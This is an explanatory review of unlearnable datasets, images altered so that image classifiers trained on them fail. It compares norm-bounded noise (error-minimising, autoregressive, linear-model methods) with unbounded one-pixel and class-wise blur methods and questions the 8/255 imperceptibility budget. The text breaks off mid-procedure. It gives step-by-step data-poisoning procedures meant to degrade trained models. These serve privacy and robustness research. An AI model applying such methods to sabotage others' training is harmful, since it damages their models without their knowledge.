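# Bounded and unbounded perturbations in unlearnable datasets, and the imperceptibility constraint

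## How altered training data stops a model from learning

An unlearnable dataset is a set of images altered before publication so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary images. The labels are unchanged, and a person can still tell what the images show. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea its name and its usual motive, which is to protect personal photographs from companies that collect training data online without asking. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a private company that gathered more than three billion face images in this way to build commercial face recognition models.

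Most methods are bounded, meaning they keep the change to each image below a fixed numerical limit, on the assumption that people will not notice a change that small. A few are unbounded and have no such limit. They may blur every image of a class in the same way or give one pixel a conspicuous colour, on the grounds that the picture keeps its meaning anyway.

### The data owner's problem

The setting has two parties. The data owner holds the original images and alters them. The trainer collects the released versions and trains a model on them without permission. (The literature is confusing here: Huang and colleagues call the data owner the "defender", while Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, give that name to the trainer.)

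Huang and colleagues assume that the data owner can alter the images only once, before release, and cannot interfere with training. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) adds that the owner does not know which network or training routine the trainer will use. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the trainer has the altered images and their labels, but neither the originals nor the alterations on their own. After release, the trainer can do anything to the images, including trying to clean them. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this and related kinds of image protection, reports that claims of protection most often fail against opponents who know the method and adapt to it.

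Researchers write the owner's aim as an optimisation problem with two levels, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

The right-hand part describes what the trainer does. There are $n$ training images. The $i$-th original image is $x_i$, a list of pixel values, and its label $y_i$ is one of $K$ classes. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is the difference between the released image and the original, so the trainer sees $x_i+\delta_i$. The model $f$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The trainer looks for the weights that minimize the total loss on the altered images. The resulting weights are written $\theta(\delta)$ because they depend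 on the perturbations.

The left-hand part describes the data owner, who wants the finished model to have the largest possible average loss (the $\mathbb{E}$) on fresh, unaltered images $x$ with labels $y$, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary images. In practice experimenters report clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The lower it is, the stronger the protection. The remaining symbol, $\Delta$, is the set of perturbations that the owner may use. (A blur is not an addition, but one can always subtract the original from the blurred image, so the notation covers it.)

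Nobody solves this problem directly for a neural network. Fowl and colleagues explain that to improve the perturbations by a single step, the owner would have to trace the effect of that step through the trainer's entire training run. Every practical method therefore optimises something easier. Fowl and colleagues choose perturbations that fool one fixed model trained on clean data. Huang and colleagues use error-minimising noise, which pushes the training loss close to zero so that little remains for training to correct. The one-pixel and blurring methods use no model. None of these procedures guarantees a high clean test loss, and the evidence for each is mainly experimental.

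Most of those experiments make two assumptions that favor the owner. The first is that the owner can alter the whole training set, although Huang and colleagues describe an owner who controls only part of it. Liu and colleagues tested partial control on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A model trained on only the clean 40% of the images reached 88.56% clean test accuracy, and adding the other 60% in altered form made almost no difference. The altered images were useless to the trainer, as intended, but the clean ones were enough to train an accurate model. The second assumption is that the trainer starts from random weights. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) examines the common alternative of fine-tuning a model that has already learned from other data.

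Perturbations are either sample-wise or class-wise. A sample-wise method makes a separate $\delta_i$ for each of the $n$ images. A class-wise method uses one pattern or operation for each of the $K$ classes, so in the simplest case the released image is $x_i+\delta_{y_i}$. Blurring and the one-pixel change count as class-wise because every image in a class gets the same operation, even though the resulting difference in pixel values varies with the image.

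Whether each image gets its own noise or a whole class shares it makes a large difference. When Huang and colleagues added small random noise to CIFAR-10 separately for each image, the network learned normally. When they gave all images of a class the same random noise, the network stopped learning anything useful after about the fifteenth pass through the data, though a trainer who stopped there could still get a good model. Class-wise patterns are also easy to make, but Yu and colleagues point out that a trainer who obtains the original of one protected image can work out the shared pattern and remove it from the other images in the class.

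### What the model learns instead

The usual explanation for why unlearnable datasets work is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. A network that has seen cows mainly on grass may classify them by the grass and fail on a cow at the beach. In another of the paper's examples, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. Unlearnable datasets create a shortcut on purpose, using a perturbation that predicts the label throughout the training data but is missing from clean images.

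Yu and colleagues gave the first strong evidence for this. They took the perturbations from several bounded methods, without the images, and tried to predict the labels with a linear model, which can only weight the pixel values and add them up. It fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the perturbations, compared with 49.9% of clean images. They then created new patterns that were linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can sort them by class. These did as much damage as the optimised perturbations. Generating them for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, took seconds, compared with dozens of hours for recent methods.

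*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a large network relies on such a crude feature, even though the real ones are still present, because of how it is trained. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, has a known tendency to stop at a solution close to its starting point. In the paper's measurements, a network trained on one-pixel data had moved much less from its initial weights when it first reached 90% training accuracy than a network trained on clean images had. This result is consistent with the explanation, but it is also consistent with others.

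A more direct check is to add perturbations to test images and see which labels the model predicts. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, trained a ResNet-18, a common medium-sized image network, on each of four unlearnable datasets. Two use unbounded perturbations, class-wise blur and the one-pixel shortcut. The other two use bounded perturbations. Autoregressive noise has a texture that follows a class-specific rule, and Regions-4 adds a faint tint to each quarter of the image. They then added to each test image the perturbation for its own class, the next class in the list, or a random class. If the perturbation alone determines the prediction, accuracy should be 100% with the image's own class, 0% with the next class and, since there are ten classes, 10% with a random class.

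| Perturbation on the test image | Class-wise blur | One pixel | Autoregressive noise | Regions-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right class | 93.17% | 86.33% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Next class | 6.38% | 0.86% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Random class | 14.88% | 12.41% | 10.40% | 10.42% |

The models classified these unseen test images almost perfectly or almost always wrongly, depending on which perturbation was present. So both families share the same basic mechanism, and it does not seem to depend on the size of the change.

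In the bottom row, a model that relied only on the perturbation would score 10% however often it misread it, because a random perturbation carries no information about the true class. The autoregressive and Regions-4 models score very close to 10%. The blur model scores almost five points more, so the image content must still have influenced its predictions somewhat. This is perhaps the opposite of what one would expect, since the blur changes the images far more than the bounded methods do.

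All four datasets tie the perturbation to the class, which makes the swap easy. For sample-wise noise, the equivalent is to shuffle perturbations between images and count how often the model's prediction matches the label that came with the perturbation. Wu and colleagues did this with error-minimising noise and got a match rate of 48.97%, compared with 72.43% for the one-pixel shortcut and about 10% for a model trained on clean data. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on several bounded methods. Their own method reached 96.36% on test images, but a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand stronger training reached only 17.97%. The variant's perturbations evidently do not work as labels that can be moved from one image to another.

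Fowl and colleagues' perturbations contain features that a network associates with another class, so training on them resembles training on wrong labels. When the researchers relabelled each altered image with the class that the fixed model predicted for it, a network trained on the relabelled images did almost as well as one trained on clean images.

The "linear" part of the original explanation has not held up entirely. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found that a linear model fits only 39.58% of autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images, yet these perturbations still prevent networks from learning. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, add that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data still classify over 30% of clean test images correctly,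 while deep networks can fall to 10%. They propose measuring mutual information instead, which is how much the features a network extracts from altered images reveal about the features of the clean ones. Across ten methods, mutual information fell roughly in step with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This makes it a useful indicator, but it is not enough by itself to identify which property of a perturbation causes the failure.

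### Two standards of success

Researchers disagree about how accurate a model trained on the altered data should ideally be. Huang and colleagues aim for the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues aim for the lowest accuracy possible, and reached 6.25%.

Liu and colleagues, who document the split, prefer the guessing standard, and they seem to be right. A model that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat has zero accuracy on those two classes, but it has learned to tell them apart. In their view, the altered data should contribute nothing, so a model trained on a set that is 30% clean and 70% altered should do exactly as well as one trained on the clean 30% alone.

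Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' main experiment supports this preference. They took networks trained on unlearnable data and retrained only the final layer on 5,000 clean images. A network that had learned nothing useful should then score about 35.97%, the accuracy they got from a network with random weights. Networks trained on data from Fowl and colleagues' method reached 69.99%, the highest of any dataset they tested, compared with 58.73% for autoregressive noise, 47.70% for the one-pixel shortcut, and 34.09% for class-wise error-minimising noise. So the method that lowers clean test accuracy the most also left the most usable knowledge in the network. For a data owner who cares about privacy as well as the trainer's test score, low clean test accuracy does not prove that the model has learned nothing from the pictures.

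### Adversarial training and the size of the change

Unlearnable data is closely related to adversarial examples and backdoors. Adversarial examples are inputs altered at test time to fool a trained model. A backdoor is a pattern planted in the training data that makes the model misbehave only when the pattern appears. The model's accuracy on clean images stays normal, so a backdoor does not protect the data.

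Adversarial training began as a defence against adversarial examples, and it is also the trainer's best-known answer to unlearnable data. Instead of minimising the loss on each released image $x_i'=x_i+\delta_i$, the trainer minimises the worst loss within some distance of it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_p\le r}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i'+\eta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is a further change that the trainer's software searches for repeatedly during training, and $r$ is the largest size it may have. The double bars denote an $l_p$ norm, which measures the size of a change; one common choice takes the largest change to any single pixel value. If the data owner's perturbation is no larger than $r$ in the same norm, then the original image, which the trainer has never seen, lies within the region where the model is trained to answer correctly.

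This gives the data owner a reason to make larger changes, and the two-level objective doesn't rule them in or out because it leaves the set $\Delta$ unspecified. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats imperceptibility as one of the two fundamental properties of unlearnable data and writes it as a norm limit. But its table of methods includes the one-pixel shortcut and class-wise blurring, both marked as having no such limit. This leaves open how large the alteration may be, and whether that should be decided by a number fixed in advance or by the people who look at the pictures.

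## What an l_p budget allows

A bounded method answers the question of size with a number. It defines the set $\Delta$ of permitted perturbations as

$$\Delta=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the budget and the subscript $p$ says which norm measures the change. The choice of norm matters as much as the choice of number, because each norm ignores something that the others count.

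### Three ways to measure a change

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole step from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, which makes 0 black and 1 full brightness. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length, and the three common norms are

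$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{j:\delta_j\neq 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\delta_j^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|$$

The $l_0$ norm is the number of changed values, regardless of how far each one moved. Some papers count changed pixels instead, so a change to all three colours of a pixel counts once. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), on detecting adversarial examples, describes $l_0$ this way. The $l_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, which can stay small when many values change slightly. The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, regardless of how many values changed.

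The most common budget is 8/255 in $l_\infty$. It lets the data owner raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by up to eight steps, independently of all the others. In whole steps that is 17 choices per value, and so about $10^{3780}$ possible perturbations of a single image (somewhat fewer if some values are too close to black or full brightness to move the whole way). The longest of them moves every value by eight steps, and its Euclidean length is

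$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

With an $l_2$ budget of 1, an owner can instead change all 3,072 values by $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$ (4.6/255) each, change about a third of them (1,016) by 8/255 each, or change one colour value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the image alone.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | $l_0$ (values) | $l_2$ | $l_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
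| Every value by 4.6/255 | 3,072 | 1.00 | 4.6/255 |
| A 16 × 16 patch, every value by 8/255 | 768 | 0.87 | 8/255 |
| One colour value from black to full brightness | 1 | 1.00 | 255/255 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 1.73 | 255/255 |

Turning one black pixel white has almost exactly the same $l_2$ length as shifting every pixel value in the image by 8/255, although the results look very different. The $l_\infty$ norm distinguishes these two changes, but *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that it gives the same size to a small change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole image.

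In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, the same $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allowed both noise that had very little effect and noise that prevented most learning. They confined class-wise noise to a square patch, placed at a random position in each image. With an 8 × 8 patch, the trained network still reached 87.23% clean test accuracy. With a 16 × 16 patch, it reached 19.19%, close to the 16.42% for noise over the whole image. The perturbation's length does not fully explain the damage, since a 24 × 24 patch did slightly less than the 16 × 16 one.

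Image size also changes what a budget permits. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values. An $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 then allows an $l_2$ length of up to 12.17, seven times the CIFAR-10 figure, because the image is seven times as wide and as high. An $l_2$ budget of 1 would be very tight at that size. If spread evenly, it would change each value by about two thirds of 1/255, which an ordinary image file cannot store. This is why Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, raised their $l_2$ budget from 1 for CIFAR-10 to 3 for the 96 × 96 images in the STL-10 benchmark. Both budgets allow a change of 4.6/255 per value when spread evenly.

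The extra room matters because a model can add up many tiny changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, the output changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. At 8/255, that is about $96m$ for a CIFAR-10 image and $4{,}722m$ for a 224 × 224 image. By comparison, changing a single colour value of average weight from black to full brightness changes the output by $m$. A limit on each value therefore only weakly limits the total effect on the model, and the limit gets weaker as images get larger.

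### Where 8/255 came from

The 8/255 limit comes from research on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the $l_\infty$ norm because an image stored with 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255. A classifier should therefore not respond to a perturbation whose every element is below that precision. This is a good argument for a limit of about 1/255, but it does not justify one eight times as large.

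*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used very different standards to set its $l_\infty$ budgets on two datasets. On ImageNet it used 0.007, which it describes as the size of the smallest bit of the image after the network's rescaling, so the budget is based on what a file can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it used 0.25, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* called the $l_\infty$ norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice".

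Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form and trained their CIFAR-10 networks with an $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255. They wanted the permitted perturbations to capture which images look alike to people. They used the $l_\infty$ limit as a natural stand-in and left better measures of similarity to future research. In their setting, the limit also defined exactly which attacks a network should withstand. A somewhat arbitrary number is acceptable for that purpose, provided that everyone uses the same one.

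Researchers mostly use a limit of 8/255 in $l_\infty$, though some lower it for certain kinds of images. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in $l_\infty$ and 0.5 in $l_2$. These limits are far from equivalent, since an $l_2$ length of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by only 2.3/255. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most datasets, "similar to all previous works", but reduces the limit to 3/255 for grayscale images of tissue, to keep the change imperceptible and avoid accidentally altering an image's true label.

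Huang and colleagues brought the convention to unlearnable data. They wanted a protected selfie to have no obvious defects, so that its owner could still use it as a profile picture. They adopted 8/255, saying that earlier adversarial research had found such changes imperceptible, but they cited no particular study. For ImageNet they doubled the budget to 16/255. Five years later, Liu and colleagues cited Huang and colleagues for the same claim about 8/255.

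This is weak support, and the weakness matters more for unlearnable datasets than for test-time research. In test-time research, the limit restricts an attacker. Here, data owners restrict themselves, mainly to preserve how the images look. The budget's value therefore depends on the assumption that people don't notice changes of that size, which should be tested on people.

### Error-minimising noise

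Huang and colleagues generate their noise by solving a problem with two minimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

Here $f$ is a source model, a network that the data owner trains only to produce the noise. Training adjusts both the weights and the perturbations to lower the same loss. The sample-wise version for CIFAR-10 is as follows.

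1. Train the source model on ten batches of images, with the current perturbations added.
2. Hold the weights fixed and go through the images. For each one, take 20 small steps that change the perturbation so as to lower the loss.
3. Clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Measure the source model's error on the altered images. If it is still 1% or more, go back to the first step.

A single step on a perturbation, with its clipping, is

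$$\delta_i\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_i-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\delta_i}\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which changing each value would raise the loss, and the minus sign moves the value the other way. Because the formula keeps only the sign of the gradient, every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$, which Huang and colleagues set to a tenth of the budget, or 0.8/255. The clip then acts on each value separately. If a step takes a value from 7.6/255 to 8.4/255, the clip lowers it to 8/255. Twenty steps are just enough to move a value from one limit to the other.

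The algorithm therefore uses the budget in two places, to clip the noise and to scale the step size. The loss does not include the budget or reward staying below the limit, so the algorithm does not search for the smallest noise that works.

Huang and colleagues stress that the source model should get much less training between noise updates than a normal model would. This is presumably because a model that already recognises the pictures has a low loss without any noise, which leaves little loss for the noise to remove. If the model still classifies the pictures poorly, the noise can lower the loss by adding a pattern that predicts the label.

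In the class-wise version, the algorithm goes through the images of a class in turn and uses each one to update the shared pattern. Huang and colleagues take one step per image instead of 20 so that the pattern does not fit any single image too closely. They also stop earlier, at 10% error, and use only a fifth of the training images to build the patterns. This takes about 10% as long as a normal training run, compared with 60% for the sample-wise version.

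The class-wise noise also lowered test accuracy more than the sample-wise noise. A ResNet-18 reached about 95% when trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, 19.93% with sample-wise noise, and 16.42% with class-wise noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.81% with sample-wise noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the direct link between a class-wise pattern and the label, which sample-wise noise lacks.

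Class-wise patterns can be made from images other than the ones they protect. Huang and colleagues made patterns from ImageNet, matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar-looking ImageNet class (deer to ox, horse to zebra), and added the patterns to the CIFAR-10 images. The accuracy of three different networks trained on the result fell to around 10%, the level of random guessing. An owner could therefore prepare the noise in advance and add it to new photographs as they arrive.

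Huang and colleagues also tried a version with no fixed budget. It replaces the inner problem with

$$\min_{\delta_i}\ c\,\|\delta_i\|_2^2+\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

where $c$, which they set to 1, is the price of a larger perturbation. Here the owner does gain by making the noise smaller, but no longer knows in advance how large it will be. The noise was still very effective, though slightly less so than with the clip. Later methods kept the clip, which makes comparison easier because every image obeys the same limit.

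### Planning for adversarial training

Adversarial training largely undoes ordinary error-minimising noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, traced the failure to the loss. The noise makes the loss small at the released image itself, but adversarial training still finds nearby points where it is large. They therefore put a simulated trainer inside the noise generator:

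$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le r}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

The innermost problem is to find the change $\eta_i$, of size at most $r$, that raises the loss the most. The middle problem is to choose noise that keeps the loss low even in this worst case. The budget $\epsilon$ limits what the owner releases, while $r$ is the strength of the adversarial training the owner is preparing for and does not directly affect the released image.

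The budget $\epsilon$ has to be larger than $r$. If $\epsilon\le r$, the simulated trainer can cancel any noise $\delta_i$ the owner picks by choosing $\eta_i=-\delta_i$, which restores the original image. No choice of noise can then push the worst-case loss below the loss on the original. A data owner who stays within 8/255 therefore cannot use this method to prepare for a trainer who also uses 8/255. Fu and colleagues found that protection was most consistent when $r$ was half the budget, or 4/255 for the usual budget of 8/255.

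This objective was not enough in practice, because ordinary transformations such as randomly cropping and flipping images broke the protection. Fu and colleagues fixed this by averaging over such transformations while making the noise. For each batch of images, the full algorithm does the following.

1. Draw five random transformations and apply each to the images with their current noise.
2. For each transformed version, take ten steps to find the most damaging $\eta_i$ within $r$.
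3. Average the five resulting gradients, move the noise one step to lower the loss, and clip it to $\epsilon$.
4. After ten rounds of this, update the source model on a transformed version with its own worst-case change.

The nesting makes the method slow. With these settings, one batch takes about 560 gradient computations, roughly 50 times the 11 needed for ordinary error-minimising noise in the same paper. The measured times on CIFAR-10 differ by a similar factor, at 22.6 hours and 0.4 hours. A later variant, *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023), trains the protective noise against random perturbations instead, which avoids the search for the worst one.

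### Autoregressive noise and the $l_2$ budget

Autoregressive noise needs no source model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues generate it from a rule in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones:

$$z_t=\beta_1z_{t-1}+\beta_2z_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8z_{t-8}$$

The eight coefficients $\beta$ belong to one class and one colour. To make a perturbation for one colour of an image, the algorithm fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers. It then slides a 3 × 3 window from left to right and from top to bottom. At each stop, the eight values already in the window determine the ninth. When all three colours are full, the algorithm cuts off the first few rows and columns, including the random start, and rescales the rest:

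$$\delta_i\leftarrow\epsilon\,\frac{\delta_i}{\|\delta_i\|_2}$$

Each image gets its own noise because the starting numbers differ, but the noise for every image in a class follows the same rule. The rules for CIFAR-10 have 240 coefficients in total. A small filter can detect a rule by taking a weighted sum of the first eight values in a window, with the rule's coefficients as weights, and subtracting the ninth value. The result is zero wherever the noise follows that rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network from such filters by hand, and it identified the class of every perturbation without any training. This helps explain why noise that a linear model fits so poorly can still be an easy shortcut for an image network.

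The algorithm uses the budget only in the final rescaling, which gives every perturbation a length of exactly $\epsilon$. That length can shrink slightly when the algorithm adds the perturbation to the image and cuts off values below black or above full brightness. Rescaling preserves the rule because it multiplies all the values by the same number, whereas clipping them one at a time would break it.

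For this reason the noise fits an $l_2$ budget better than an $l_\infty$ one. A perturbation may contain a few unusually large values, and bringing those under 8/255 without clipping requires shrinking the whole pattern. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this, the trained network's clean test accuracy rose from 11.75% to 20.49%. They suspect that rescaling is not the best way to meet the $l_\infty$ limit.

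They also measured what happens when the $l_2$ budget falls from 1 to 0.5, after remaking several rival methods to fit the same norm.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy at $l_2$ budget 1 | Accuracy at $l_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 14.28% |
| Error-minimising | 26.94% | 48.07% |
| Regions-4 (four tinted quarters) | 20.75% | 57.48% |
| Class-wise random | 18.45% | 93.76% |

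At the smaller budget, random noise gives no protection, while autoregressive noise loses very little of its effectiveness. The protection possible within a budget therefore depends heavily on the pattern the owner adds. The comparison is a little unfair to error-minimising noise, which Huang and colleagues designed for the $l_\infty$ norm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to keep its sign-based steps even under an $l_2$ limit, because steps suited to $l_2$ did not reduce the error enough.

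### Perturbations from a linear model

All the bounded methods above date from 2022 or earlier, apart from the 2023 variant. Perturbation-induced linearization, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, obtains comparable protection from a much simpler source model. They train a linear classifier on the clean images and then hold it fixed. For each image $x_i$ they look for a pattern $u_i$ that minimises

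$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(u_i),y_i\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x_i-u_i),\text{uniform}\big)$$

where $g$ is the linear classifier. The first term is the cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, and it is small when the classifier can read the correct label from the pattern alone. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is small when the classifier gives every class the same probability after seeing the image with the pattern removed. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so most of the weight is on the first term.

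The released image is $x_i-u_i$, so the perturbation is $\delta_i=-u_i$. To the extent that a network behaves like the linear classifier, it gets little information from the picture and a strong but sign-reversed signal from the pattern. The network can learn the reversed link between pattern and label as easily as the original one. The reversal doesn't affect the budget, because $-u_i$ and $u_i$ have the same norm.

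The budget enters as it does for error-minimising noise. The algorithm updates each pattern 30 times with sign-based steps and clips every value to ±8/255 after each update. (The paper gives the step size as 8/255 in the main text and as a tenth of that in its detailed settings. With the larger figure, a single step could use up the whole budget.)

A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 12.77% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 2.26%, compared with 66.00% after training on clean images. Liu and colleagues kept the budget at 8/255 for this subset, half of what Huang and colleagues had used for ImageNet.

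They argue that a linear source model is enough because unlearnable data makes deep networks behave more like linear ones. They tested this with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, which works best on models that are close to linear. At a strength of 1/255, the attack lowered accuracy by 44.4 points for a network trained on half altered and half clean data, and by 28.0 points for one trained on clean data alone. Seven other methods had the same kind of effect. These results fit the argument but are indirect evidence, because a network can be easy to attack for other reasons.

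The main gain is speed. Liu and colleagues timed the generation of a full set of CIFAR-10 perturbations:

| Method | Usual budget on CIFAR-10 | How the algorithm applies it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ | Clip after each noise update | 27.5 minutes |
| Robust error-minimising | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ | Clip after each noise update | 15.1 hours |
| Autoregressive | 1 in $l_2$ | One rescaling at the end | 4.2 hours |
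| Perturbation-induced linearization | 8/255 in $l_\infty$ | Clip after each noise update | 41 seconds |

The new method is over 1,300 times as fast as the robust one, but it gives much less protection against adversarial training at small radii. Smaller differences in speed mean less because timings depend on the implementation. Liu and colleagues measured about 11 hours for the method of Fowl and colleagues, while Fu and colleagues had measured half an hour using their own version. The autoregressive method also requires a one-time search for coefficients. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues spent about 11 hours on a single processor finding ten sets that were different enough from one another, then used the same sets on three image collections.

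## Perturbations made without a norm limit: one pixel and class-wise blur

The one-pixel shortcut and class-wise blur are not clipped or rescaled to fit a budget, as bounded perturbations are. The one-pixel shortcut overwrites the same pixel with the same extreme colour in every image of a class. Class-wise blur, also known as CUDA, applies the same filter to every image of a class. Neither needs a source model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to keep data out of models or remove it later, groups both with autoregressive noise as shortcuts made without gradients. Both still restrict the data owner, but they limit the operation rather than the size of the change.

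### Choosing the pixel

Wu and colleagues choose a pixel for each class separately. A candidate consists of a position and a target colour $\xi=(\xi_1,\xi_2,\xi_3)$. For each image in the class, they measure how far the pixel at that position is from the target:

$$d(x)=|x_1-\xi_1|+|x_2-\xi_2|+|x_3-\xi_3|$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the pixel's red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1. The candidate's score is

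$$G=\frac{\text{mean of } d(x) \text{ over the class}}{\text{variance of } d(x) \text{ over the class}}$$

The score is high if overwriting the pixel makes a large change that is nearly the same in every image. The procedure on CIFAR-10 is as follows.

1. Take the 5,000 training images of one class.
2. Compute the score for each of the 32 × 32 positions with each of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all 0 or 1 (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta). This makes 8,192 candidates.
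3. Write the best candidate's colour into its position in all 5,000 images.
4. Do the same for the next class.

Wu and colleagues restrict the search to eight colours because they consider the unrestricted problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly as it grows. That seems too strong, because the number of combinations of colour and position grows only in proportion to the size of the image. An image file can store about 16.8 million colours, which gives about 17 billion combinations for a 32-by-32 image. The restriction is still a sensible shortcut, since the extreme colours are furthest from most natural pixels.

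The variance strongly affects the result. For example, in a class of four images, overwriting pixel A might change them by 2.7, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.9, while overwriting pixel B might change them by 2.4, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.0. Pixel B has the larger average change (2.85 against 2.8), but it scores only 42, while pixel A scores 560. The mean can never exceed 3, but the variance can be very close to zero, so the pixel with the most consistent changes usually scores highest.

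The winning change is always large, though, with a mean of at least 1.5, half of the largest possible change. The distances from any pixel to two opposite colours, such as black and white, add up to exactly 3, so the two distances have the same variance. The search therefore always ranks the colour that is further away on average above its opposite.

The score uses only the images of the class itself. A good shortcut should also be rare in the other nine classes, but the search doesn't check for this, and nothing prevents two classes from getting the same pixel. Even so, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached only 15.56% clean test accuracy, compared with 94.01% after training on clean images. When Wu and colleagues gave each class a random position and a random colour instead, the average accuracy over ten runs was 50.67%, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points.

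They also tested position and colour separately. Accuracy was 46.22% with the chosen positions and a random colour in each image, and 85.34% with one colour per class and a varying position, so colour alone gave little protection. This is a bit surprising, because convolutional networks apply the same small filters everywhere in an image and should detect a coloured dot wherever it is. Perhaps the extreme colours occur naturally in too many other images to identify a class.

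An owner doesn't need the full collection to choose the pixels. Wu and colleagues ran the search on 1% of the training images, or about 50 per class, and applied the chosen pixels to all of them. Accuracy was 32.87%, and it stayed about the same (32.10%) when they added random noise of up to 8/255 to the images left out of the search. Someone who keeps adding photographs could therefore reuse the same pixels, although the protection is clearly weaker than with a full search.

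### Blurring each class with its own filter

Sadasivan and colleagues alter the whole image. Their method has two settings, the filter size $k$ and the blur parameter $p_b$.

1. For each class, make a grid of $k\times k$ numbers. Set one randomly chosen entry to 1 and draw the others at random between 0 and $p_b$, using a secret seed.
2. Lay this filter over each pixel of each image in the class. Multiply every entry by the pixel value underneath it, and add up the products to get the new value.
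3. Divide the whole image by its largest value, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.

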